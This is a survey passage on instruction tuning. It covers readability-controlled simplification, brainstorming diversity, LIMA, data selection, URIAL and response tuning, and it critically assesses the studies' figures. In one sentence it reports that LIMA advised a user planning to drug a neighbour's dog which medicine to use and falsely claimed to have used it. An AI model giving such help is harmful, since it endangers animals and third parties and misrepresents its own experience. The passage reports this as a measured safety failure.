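Human judges can also distinguish a simplification that rewords a sentence heavily from one that loses its meaning. In *Analysing Zero-Shot Readability-Controlled Sentence Simplification* (2024), three people rated 45 outputs from each of GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They marked the main idea as lost in 3.7% of ratings for GPT-4-Turbo and 14.1% for Llama. GPT-4-Turbo had ranked last for preserving meaning on an automatic similarity score, probably because it reworded sentences more heavily.

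### Simplifying to a requested level

A teacher who wants a text for a particular class may need to ask for something more precise than "simpler." In *Taming CATS*, Hubarava and Gao (2026) trained models that were already instruction-tuned to aim for a given grade level. A program calculated the grade level of each human-written simplification and put it in a tag at the start of the answer, so the model learned what kind of text follows each tag. When someone uses the model, the software starts the answer with the tag for the desired level and the model continues from there.

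The best results were on public administration texts, where Qwen3-8B missed the requested grade by 1.0 on average. On medical texts, Wikipedia and news, it missed by 2.2 to 2.4 grades. Training improved Llama-3.1-8B's control on public administration texts, reducing its average error from 6.5 grades to 2.2, but on Wikipedia sentences the error rose slightly, from 2.7 to 2.9.

Hubarava and Gao also tried to control length, but with less success. In most of their datasets, the simplified sentence is about as long as the original. A model trained on these pairs gets many examples of sentences rewritten in easier words but almost none of sentences cut to half their length, so it has little chance to learn what a request for half the length means.

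Another way to reach a target reading level is to generate many versions and choose one. In *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification*, Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues (2025) report on a competition in which 20 teams simplified English texts for language learners to level A2 or B1 of the Common European Framework, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most proficient. A trained classifier estimated the level of each output.

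The winning team used six models to generate up to 120 versions of each text, then selected among them by level and meaning. According to the classifier, every selected text was at exactly the right level. A team that used a single round of prompting had a typical error of 0.7 levels. The models could already produce suitable text within 120 attempts, though not reliably in one.

The perfect score calls for some caution. Two other runs with no error came from a team that chose its outputs using the organisers' classifier, so they were bound to do well on it. The classifier also disagreed with the experienced teachers who wrote the reference simplifications, typically by 0.6 levels, so a text that beats theirs on this measure is not necessarily more suitable for a learner.

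Selected answers can also be used as training data, so that the model needs fewer attempts later. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training YandexGPT with two such methods. Rejection sampling generates several answers and trains the model on the good ones. Direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers, making the better one more probable relative to the worse. By an automatic measure, the best model reached the target level in 87% of cases. A manual check found that 75% of the texts had suitable grammar for their level. A1 was the hardest target, probably because its small vocabulary leaves few ways to express the original meaning.

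### Brainstorming

A base model can produce ideas if the prompt is an unfinished list, like the list of baby names that GPT-3 customers wrote. Demonstrations of brainstorming teach the model to start the list itself when the prompt is only a request.

If a demonstration gives "towel rail" as the second use for a ladder, training makes those words more probable at that point and the alternatives less probable, including equally good ones. Across thousands of such demonstrations, the ideas vary but the layout stays much the same, so the form of a list should be easy to learn. Because the loss doesn't measure originality, any improvement in the quality of ideas has to come from how well the writers of the demonstrations chose them.

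Wan and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They asked ChatGPT to divide rewriting and brainstorming into smaller tasks, divide some of those again, and write 500 requests with answers for each task. A filter removed requests that overlapped too much with earlier ones. They then tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 of the resulting examples for each domain.

The measure of success was the beat rate, the share of comparisons that a model won, excluding ties, with ChatGPT as the judge. The opponent was the same base model tuned on 10,000 examples that ChatGPT had generated without the division into tasks. With only 2,000 examples, the new brainstorming model had a beat rate of almost 80%. Raising the number of examples to 32,000 improved the rate by just 1.4% for brainstorming, but by 35.4% for rewriting.

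One would expect this if brainstorming demonstrations mostly teach a form that a model picks up quickly, while rewriting involves many different operations. But Wan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, not originality, so a model could have gone on to produce more original ideas without raising its beat rate. The rewriting figure is also uncertain, since the test had only 94 requests and about half the comparisons in the main experiment were ties.

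In the same work, the brainstorming model beat one trained on human-curated data 94% of the time, but the curated data came from three question-answering datasets with answers about two words long. A model trained to reply with a name or a date will lose a brainstorming comparison to almost any model that writes a list. The result shows that the wrong demonstrations can teach the wrong form, but it is weak evidence about whether people or models write better demonstrations.

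### Does tuning narrow the range of ideas?

Several studies have found that models give more uniform answers after tuning and RLHF. This would make them less useful for brainstorming, where a person may ask several times and hope for something new. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, confirmed that answers become more alike but questioned whether useful information disappears.

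The study used two sets of open-ended questions, one with 434 short questions on disputed topics and the other with 50 broader questions, including requests for advice. It compared the base model Llama 2, the same model with three example questions and answers in its prompt, and Llama 2 Chat, all with 7 billion parameters. Each model answered every question five times.

To measure similarity, Lake and colleagues reduced each answer to its set of distinct word stems. The score for two answers is the number of stems they share divided by the number that appear in either. An answer with the stems "shelf, trellis, rail" and another with "shelf, rail, bench, rack" share two stems out of five and score 0.4. The researchers averaged this score over all pairs of answers to the same question. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

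| Questions | Model | Similarity | Helpfulness | Length relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed topics | Base | 0.17 | 2.21 | 1 |
| | Base with examples | 0.23 | 4.00 | 5.5 |
| | Chat | 0.36 | 4.78 | 11.1 |
| Broader questions | Base | 0.11 | 3.08 | 1 |
| | Base with examples | 0.24 | 4.34 | 1.8 |
| | Chat | 0.34 | 4.94 | 3.7 |

The chat model's answers were two to three times as similar to one another as the base model's. They were also far longer and more helpful. Some of the base model's variety was text that did not answer the question, such as a block of code, which is no use for brainstorming.

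Lake and colleagues looked for information that the base model gave and the chat model left out. They compared each chat answer with five base answers by measuring word overlap and having GPT-4 judge whether the chat answer covered the same content. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, while the helpful ones mostly contained things the chat model also mentioned. On disputed topics, the base model usually argued for yes or for no, while the chat model more often presented both sides, and did so consistently.

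They describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where a model's separate answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers a range of reasonable views. In their account, tuning reduces variety between answers and increases it within each one. In their second study, they test whether prompting alone can make the base model give the chat model's answers.

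The reply is persuasive for someone who wants a balanced answer to a disputed question, but weaker for brainstorming, because GPT-4 judged which missing content was useful and might give a low helpfulness score to a strange suggestion that leads somewhere good. Longer answers do not fully explain the similarity either. On disputed topics, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were less than half as long as those of the base model given examples, but about twice as similar to one another, at 0.45.

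The experiment cannot show how much of the narrowing came from demonstrations, because Llama 2 Chat had both instruction tuning and RLHF. But putting three demonstrations in the base model's prompt, with no further training or human rankings, produced about a third of the rise in similarity on disputed topics and more than half on the broader questions. Part of the loss of variety therefore seems to come from answering the question in a consistent form.

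The number of people asking also matters. Suppose five cafés in the same town each ask for a list of possible names. A base model might give them five different lists with some useless entries, while a chat model gives all five nearly the same good list. If that list includes the best names from the base model's lists, the coverage test used by Lake and colleagues shows no loss, but two of the cafés may end up with the same name.

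## How many examples are enough, and what must they be like?

Wan and colleagues gained little from giving their brainstorming model more than 2,000 examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how little data a general assistant needs. They tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, and named the model LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment". Its answers compared well enough with those of commercial assistants for the researchers to conclude that models learn almost everything in pretraining.

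### What the thousand examples contained

| Source | Examples | Mean prompt length (tokens) | Mean answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |

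Three-quarters of the answers came from people writing for other people on public websites. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 more and took 50 from the collection by Wang and colleagues, one from each of 50 tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing.

The set has few requests but a lot of text. Multiplying out the table gives about 685,000 tokens of answers, slightly more than the 620,000 in all of InstructGPT's demonstrations. More than half of the 685,000 comes from wikiHow, although training cut off any text beyond 2,048 tokens.

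The researchers wanted varied prompts and uniform answers. To vary the prompts, they sampled fairly evenly across Stack Exchange's many sites, from physics to cooking, and across wikiHow's 19 categories. To make the answers uniform, they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short or very long, used "I" or "my", or referred to other answers. In wikiHow articles, they replaced the usual opening, "This article", with "The following answer". When they wrote answers themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it. For example, they answered a request for a book club invitation with a line introducing an example email, followed by the email. Early experiments suggested that this consistent format improved the model.

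Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for 15 passes through the data and had to decide which saved version, or checkpoint, to keep. The usual guide is perplexity on text held out of training. Perplexity is e raised to the mean loss per token, so the invented "Paris" example has a perplexity of 4.6 before training and 1.3 afterwards. Lower is normally better, but as LIMA trained, its perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose while ChatGPT gave the model's own answers higher grades. Ouyang and colleagues had met the same problem and used a reward model to choose. Zhou and colleagues chose by hand, using 50 development prompts, and picked a checkpoint between the fifth and tenth passes. Although LIMA was not trained on human preferences, human judgement of its answers helped select the checkpoint.

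### How people rated LIMA

The test had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 that a second group of the researchers wrote. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer next to another model's and chose the better one, or marked neither as significantly better. Alpaca 65B was LIMA's base model tuned on 52,000 examples. DaVinci003 was an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

| Opponent | LIMA preferred | Neither | Opponent preferred |
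|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Zhou and colleagues report that workers rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and DaVinci003's in 65%. Both figures include ties. When workers had a preference, they chose LIMA over GPT-4 only 24% of the time. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 may be due to chance. If people liked the two models equally, a gap that large would still appear in about one in twelve tests of this size.

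The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, rating 25 as excellent, 19 as acceptable and 6 as failures. For 43 of the 50 prompts, the training data contained a similar kind of request, such as one for advice or a letter. To test LIMA on kinds of request missing from its training data, they added 13 more such prompts to the remaining seven. Of these 20 answers, nine were excellent, seven acceptable and four failures. In response to one prompt, LIMA wrote the requested stand-up routine about an electricity company in the style of the comedian George Carlin.

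Some behaviours appeared after very few examples. Thirteen of LIMA's training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, with answers that refused at least part of the request and explained why. After training, the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address, but when a user described a plan to drug a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a medicine and claimed to have used it on dogs before, much as a forum member might. Thirteen examples were evidently enough to teach it to refuse obvious cases, but not to refuse less obvious ones reliably.

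LIMA's 1,000 training examples each had a single request and a single answer, and in ten live conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. The researchers added 30 dialogues, ten they wrote themselves and 20 they adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and trained again from the base model. The new version failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Early versions also struggled with requests that specified the parts of an answer. After the researchers added six examples with such requirements, including a product page with named sections, LIMA could write a marketing plan under five given headings, though no training example was a marketing plan. Only a few test prompts support this last result, but six examples can hardly have taught the model what goes into a marketing plan, so that knowledge must have come from pretraining.

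### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues use "alignment" for the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Pretraining text contains many ways to respond to a question, including jokes, further questions and helpful answers. On this view, tuning teaches the model which of them to use. Zhou and colleagues infer that if alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

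The corollary is easier to test than the hypothesis, but confirming it doesn't prove the hypothesis. A small dataset could also succeed because it teaches something that takes little data to convey, such as a shop's telephone number. The word "sufficiently" is also vague, since safe answers to 80% of sensitive prompts might be sufficient for a research model but unacceptable in a product.

Critics object that the study relied on preference judgements and included no standard benchmarks. People comparing two pleasant, well-organised answers may not notice that one is wrong, so their choices could mostly reflect style. Defenders usually reply that people's preferences are closer to what users care about, and that benchmarks have their own faults, such as incorrect answer keys and questions that have leaked into pretraining data. Both points are fair, but the hypothesis is about knowledge and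 capabilities, which preference tests measure poorly.

Comparing LIMA with GPT-4 or Claude also mixes the effects of tuning and pretraining, since each company had its own base model. LIMA's losses may come from a weaker base model, in which case they aren't evidence against small datasets, but its ties don't show that the companies' extra post-training was useless either. Alpaca 65B is the only model in the comparison with the same base model as LIMA, and LIMA's clear win over it is the study's best evidence that 1,000 examples can be better than 52,000.

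The test prompts were not very independent of the training data. Separate groups of researchers wrote the training and test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge significant contact between the groups beforehand, which left shared assumptions visible in the data. The 20 unfamiliar prompts were meant to address this, and LIMA did about as well on them as on the rest, though each answer counts for five percentage points. The researchers did not report how the other assistants handled the 30 safety prompts, so there is no comparison for LIMA's safety result.

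### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so little data was enough, Zhou and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different training sets and asked ChatGPT to grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

To test diversity, they compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 from wikiHow, where the answers are good but every prompt is a "how to" question. Stack Exchange produced significantly better results. To test quality, they removed the filters from the Stack Exchange sample, and the grade fell by about half a point. To test quantity, they increased the filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold, and the grade stayed level.

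The diversity result is the least certain, because the two sources differ in more than their prompts. The wikiHow answers are over three times as long, and the researchers accept that such differences may have affected the result. The grading scheme's top grade describes an answer with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so a model could improve its grade by learning a layout. The quantity test only added more data of the same kind. A plateau in helpfulness grades also does not mean that every ability stops improving, and mathematics and reasoning scores can follow a different pattern.

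### Larger comparisons

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, supplied the benchmark results that *LIMA* lacked. They trained more than 1,000 models from 12 base models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using ten datasets. For a fair comparison, they drew 1,000 examples at random from each dataset and trained with the same settings. They tested the models on mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, examinations and instruction following.

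Their findings support *LIMA* on quantity. They trained three base models on either 1,000 or 20,000 examples from the same dataset, and the larger number did not consistently improve accuracy.

Harada and colleagues found that LIMA's data brought no substantial advantage over random samples from Alpaca or UltraChat, two collections of machine-written text, which does not support the case for careful selection. This comparison may be flawed. They list LIMA's data at 1,330 examples, which is the total of the 1,000 training examples, the 30 dialogues and the 300 test prompts. The test prompts have no answers, and Harada and colleagues do not mention removing them, so some may have ended up in the training sample.

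The effect depended on both the type of data and the base model. Alpaca and UltraChat generally helped, mathematics data helped most with mathematics, and FLAN's data lowered most scores. Some base models gained from almost every dataset and others from very few, and two datasets that complemented each other in one model could conflict in another.

The best predictor of improvement was how familiar the training text already was to the base model, as measured by perplexity. Datasets with low perplexity before tuning tended to produce larger gains, while similarity of subject between the training and test data predicted little. This is compatible with the earlier finding about LIMA's checkpoints, which was that perplexity on one fixed set of answers rose during training. If tuning mainly draws out what a model can already do, we would expect familiar text to work best. But this is a correlation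 across ten datasets, and familiar text may also differ in quality or layout.

*OpenDataArena* (2025) extends this approach to more than 120 datasets, tuning the same base model separately on each. Such comparisons matter because developers usually change the base model and the data together, which makes it impossible to tell which caused an improvement.

### Choosing examples from a larger pool

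If a thousand examples are enough, a well-chosen thousand may work even better. Researchers have proposed many ways to score examples and keep the best. A fair test compares the chosen subset with both the whole pool and a random subset of the same size, since a smaller set sometimes gives better results simply because it is smaller.

Random subsets can do surprisingly well. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) trained two models on 10,000 random examples from each of three collections of 52,000 to 100,000. For one model, the random subset beat the full collection all three times, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. For the other, the full collection won all three times, by 1.1 to 1.6 points. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so they may have had little to gain from more. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) started from the base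 model LLaMA-7B and found that random subsets with 1% to 15% of Alpaca's examples always did worse than all of Alpaca, while subsets chosen by the method it was testing did better.

Selection gets harder as the pool grows. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that many proposed methods did worse than random selection when the pool contained millions of examples, though a simple method based on the model's internal representations of the text did better. *H-MSAE* (2026) chose 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tulu 3, a public collection, to cover many different concepts. Models trained on these examples beat models trained on either a random 50,000 or the full collection. Selection is also difficult for current AI agents. In *DataSense-Bench* (2026), six agents chose training data for a test of calling software functions. The best agent's selections gave an average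 accuracy of 36.53%, compared with 34.75% for random selection.

Diversity also helped in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), which chose examples by how well they worked as demonstrations in a prompt. Training on the chosen examples worked better than training on the full dataset, even without steps to keep them varied, and those steps improved the results further. Adding more examples helped at first, but later additions helped little or even did harm, as they increasingly repeated what the set already contained.

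It is less clear what makes an individual example good. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) tested common measures of quality by dividing examples into low, middle and high groups on each measure and training a separate model on each group. The share of an example's text that belongs to the answer predicted its usefulness better than the more popular measures did. Where the loss counts only answer tokens, an example that is mostly prompt provides little to learn from.

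### How much does the wording of the instruction matter?

The experiments above vary whole examples. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed only the instructions. They trained a model with 770 million parameters on the tasks that Wang and colleagues had collected. For classification tasks, they cut each task definition down to a list of the permitted labels. For tasks that required written text, they removed the definition. Models trained and tested with these stripped-down instructions did almost as well as those given the full instructions.

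In another experiment, they kept the definitions but gave each training prompt a worked example with a wrong answer in the right format. With up to 50 training examples per task, this made almost no difference, and with 200 the models trained on correct examples were slightly better. Wrong examples in the prompt at test time did lower the scores, so the models evidently used the examples they saw.

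Much of the improvement on classification tasks came from learning the form of the answer. The untuned model produced a permitted label 27% of the time and was correct 12.8% of the time. Training on one example per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%, but picking a permitted label at random would be correct 42.6% of the time. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model had learned more than which labels were permitted.

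These results also show that T0's poor score on this collection understated how well it could do the tasks. T0 gave a permitted label only 65% of the time. When Kung and Peng restricted it to permitted labels, its classification accuracy rose from 34% to 51%, higher than that of a small Tk-Instruct under the same restriction.

The experiment with stripped-down definitions does not show that tuned models ignore instructions, because its prompts also contained worked examples, from which a model could often infer the task. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, which had learned from 52,000 different instructions. On tasks requiring written text, its score fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when they removed the definitions, even though each prompt still contained an example. Instructions also mattered for the editing model that Raheja and colleagues trained, because it might have to paraphrase the same sentence,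 simplify it or make it more formal.

The Task-Specificity Score turns this difference into a number. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, start from an instruction I, an input text X and an answer Y. A model reads the input without the answer and writes K other instructions that someone might plausibly give for it, I₁ to I_K. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, then calculates how probable the answer is under each instruction. The score is

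TSS = log [ p(Y | I, X) / ( (1/K) Σ p(Y | Iₖ, X) ) ].

Suppose the input is a news paragraph and K is 4. The French answer has a probability of 0.02 under "Translate this into French" and averages 0.001 under the four alternatives, so its score is log 20, or about 3.0. A one-sentence summary might also have a probability of 0.02 under its own instruction but average 0.01 under the alternatives, because it would suit "Give the main point" just as well. Its score is log 2, or about 0.7. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a model can learn more about the effect of the instruction from the translation.

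Kadasi and colleagues used the score, and a version that adds harder alternatives and a measure of fluency, to choose training data for three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. When they kept only 5% of the data, the best method beat a random 5% in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The gain averaged 0.7 points on the sum of four test scores, or less than 0.2 points per test, and some of it must come from picking the best of several methods after seeing the results. The clearest success was with Llama, which scored a total of 147.3 when trained on the selected 45% of Alpaca, compared with 141.2 on a random 45% and 139.4 on the full dataset.

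The wording of an instruction can also affect a model's answers too much. Users phrase the same request in many ways, and a model should answer all of them equally well. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, asked whether tuning on a single wording makes a model more reliable with others. The models had already been through general instruction tuning, and the task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi scored the quality of each model's rankings from 0 to 1 under ten rewordings of the instruction that were not used in training, and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ten scores.

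| Model | Sensitivity before tuning | After tuning with a short instruction | After tuning with a detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Before tuning, the smallest model scored from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the wording. Tuning cut the two smaller models' sensitivity by 54% to 71%, although they were trained on only one wording. The largest model was fairly stable before tuning, and neither tuned version's change in sensitivity was statistically reliable. But the difference between those two versions was reliable, so the choice of training instruction affected how well the model handled other phrasings. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar difference that was not statistically reliable, and Mistral-7B showed none.

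The scoring method can also change the conclusion. On a product-search task, Qwen3-8B appeared more sensitive after tuning when Choi scored its written answers. That pattern disappeared when Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels, even though almost all the written answers had been valid labels.

A model can have low sensitivity without understanding its instructions. A model that ignored its instructions completely would have a sensitivity of zero on Choi's measure, and the models that Kung and Peng trained on stripped-down definitions came close to ignoring theirs. A better test would also change the instruction's meaning and check that the answer changes with it.

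## Can a model follow instructions without training on instruction–response pairs?

Kung and Peng stripped down the instructions but still trained their models on prompts paired with answers. Other researchers have removed more of the usual training. Some kept the weights unchanged and put a few examples in the prompt. Others trained on answers without their instructions, trained on a single task such as writing poems, or replaced training with three hand-written rules. Except for a model trained on chess games, the resulting systems followed instructions far better than a base model does.

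### How often base and tuned models agree

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token. A tuned model answered a request, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the tuned model's token.

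Across 1,000 requests, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its first three choices 92.2% of the time. Lin and colleagues call tokens outside the first three shifted. These made up between 5% and 8% of tokens in three pairs of models, two of which involved no RLHF. In one answer, the key word "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the dog's size were the base model's first choices. Shifted tokens tended to be words such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "Remember", which set the tone, introduce a list or begin a refusal. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts.

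The count makes the two models look more alike than they would if each wrote its own answer, because the base model is always given a good answer to continue. Once an answer has begun "Thank you for asking! The", a sensible reply is a likely continuation. On its own, the base model would make a different first choice about once every four or five tokens on average, and would then have to continue from its own text. The differences are also largest at the start of an answer, where they most affect what kind of text follows.

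Training that changes only a few tokens can still change a model substantially. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which of the other moves to change could be very complicated. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, provides an example from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One trained model had almost the same probabilities as its base model at more than 98% of positions, yet it solved about 25% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while the base model solved 8%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions but took about 38 tokens in each, under 4%, from the trained model, which raised the base model's accuracy to 25%. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy back to 8%, although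 most of those tokens looked reasonable to a reader.

In that study, supervised training on demonstrations changed more positions than reinforcement learning did. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found the same difference using Lin and colleagues' counting method. Many of the tokens that supervised training shifted were related to formatting.

### Examples in the prompt

If base models already make most of the same choices, a good prompt might supply the rest. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and called the method URIAL. The prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three requests with answers. One request is for common types of renewable energy, and another is for ways a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights. The last is for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money, and its answer is a refusal with a suggestion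 to talk to someone. The researchers wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it helps and a closing remark.

OpenAI models acted as judges, scoring each tested model from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the average of the six scores.

| Base model | Request only, in a simple template | With URIAL | Tuned version |
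|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL did better than the developer's own tuning for two of the three models. The style of the examples mattered a good deal. Plainly written examples raised Llama-2-7B's score only to 3.18, and choosing examples similar to each new request raised it to 3.72. Some of URIAL's advantage may come from showing the model the qualities the judges scored, such as engagement, but its helpfulness score also rose, from 3.05 to 4.22. Lin and colleagues say tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

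*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench. In this benchmark, a model answers a request and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
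| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Lin and colleagues had tested both of the models that gave better first answers with URIAL. When Zhao and colleagues averaged scores over the two turns, the tuned version scored higher in all nine pairs. Many of these tuned versions had also been through RLHF or similar training, so the gap reflects more than the effect of demonstrations.

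URIAL answers follow-up questions poorly partly because all its examples end after one exchange. Adding a second exchange to each example raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. LIMA had improved similarly after Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to its training data.

Adding examples to the prompt stopped improving scores for first answers after 10 to 30 examples, although Llama-3.1-8B had room for more than 200. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on the same kind of examples. For Mistral-7B, prompting and training gave almost identical scores for first answers up to 50 examples, and training scored higher with more than that. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and training needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt.

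Training on single exchanges worked clearly better for follow-ups than putting such exchanges in the prompt. The model handled a second turn better as the researchers trained it on more examples. Adding more examples to the prompt made it worse, until it scored below a base model with no examples. The prompted models seem to have copied the one-question, one-answer pattern too closely, whereas the trained models learned something that carried over to longer conversations.

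### Can a prompt reproduce a tuned model's answers?

A prompted model could score well while giving quite different answers from the tuned one. In their second study, Lake and colleagues tried to get the base model Llama 2 to give the same answers as Llama 2 Chat. They began with URIAL's three examples, then replaced the human-written answers with answers from the chat model. Next they chose example questions that resembled the test question. In the most helpful version, they gave the base model GPT-4's summary of the chat model's answer to the test question as a hint in the prompt.

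For each question, they compared five answers from the base model with one from the chat model, measuring the overlap of word stems as in their first study. These are the results for disputed topics.

| Prompt for the base model | Closest of five answers | Average of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Three human-written answers | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Three answers from the chat model | 0.26 | 0.22 |
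| Chat model's answers to similar questions | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Three chat answers, with summaries as hints | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Two answers from the chat model to the same question have an average similarity of 0.36, so the best prompt came fairly close. It came closer on the broader questions, with a similarity of 0.33 compared with 0.34 between the chat model's own answers. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuned behaviour can be recovered from the base model without changing its weights.

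That reading is slightly generous because it compares the closest of five base answers with the chat model's average. On disputed topics, the averages are 0.25 and 0.36. The hint also reveals part of the answer. Lake and colleagues argue that a model has an ability if a prompt can consistently evoke it. That is reasonable for a way of answering, but not for a fact that the prompt supplied. Still, most of the improvement came before any hints. Examples alone raised the closest match from 0.11 to 0.27, and the hints added only another 0.04.

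The recovered answers were also not quite as good. With hints, the base model scored 4.38 for helpfulness on disputed topics and 4.60 on broader questions, compared with 4.78 and 4.94 for the chat model. The study left out coding, rewriting and summarising, so it doesn't show whether a base model would match a tuned one at simplifying a paragraph.

### Training on answers alone

The examples in a prompt contain requests, answers and the pairing between them. Zhao and colleagues tested the effects of these parts separately, using MT-Bench scores for first-turn answers.

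| Contents of URIAL's three examples | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Requests without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without requests | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer moved to another request | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Example answers without requests worked almost as well as correct request–answer pairs. Mismatched pairs were worse than no examples, so the match between request and answer did affect the models when the prompt contained both. With six examples, correct pairs had a clearer lead over answers alone, 7.81 to 6.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, though the researchers had picked the three extra examples for how well they worked as pairs.

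Hewitt and colleagues trained a model on the answers in LIMA's dataset but left the user's turn empty, a method they call response tuning. In the notation used earlier, p(rₜ | I, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) becomes p(rₜ | r₁, …, rₜ₋₁). For instance, the training data includes a tiramisu recipe but not the request for it. The researchers gave the model instructions only when they tested it.

Llama-2-7B tuned on responses alone won 43.3% of comparisons against the same base model tuned on LIMA's full instruction–response pairs, and OLMo-7B won 43.7% in the same test. Without any tuning, the two models won 2.4% and 4.7%. Pairing responses with instructions therefore helped, but most of the improvement over the base models did not depend on it.

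Some answers might reveal their instructions, for example by starting with "Here are some common concerns about using tree planting projects". GPT-4 identified 99 of the 1,030 answers as rephrasing the request at the start, and rewrote those openings. Response-tuned OLMo then won 43.3% of comparisons with a model tuned on full pairs with the same rewritten answers, so rephrasing was not the main reason response tuning worked. The words "user" and "assistant" in the markers might also have hinted at what to do, but replacing them with "A" and "B" only lowered Llama's win rate to 41.8%.

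How can a model learn to answer requests it never saw in training? Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model already connects instructions with suitable answers, but gives every proper answer too low a probability to produce it. They tested this by taking two instructions with their responses and checking whether

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction),

where response′ belongs to the other instruction. A model that ignored the instruction would pass about half the time.

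| Model | Base model passes | Instruction-tuned model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 74.5% | 74.3% |

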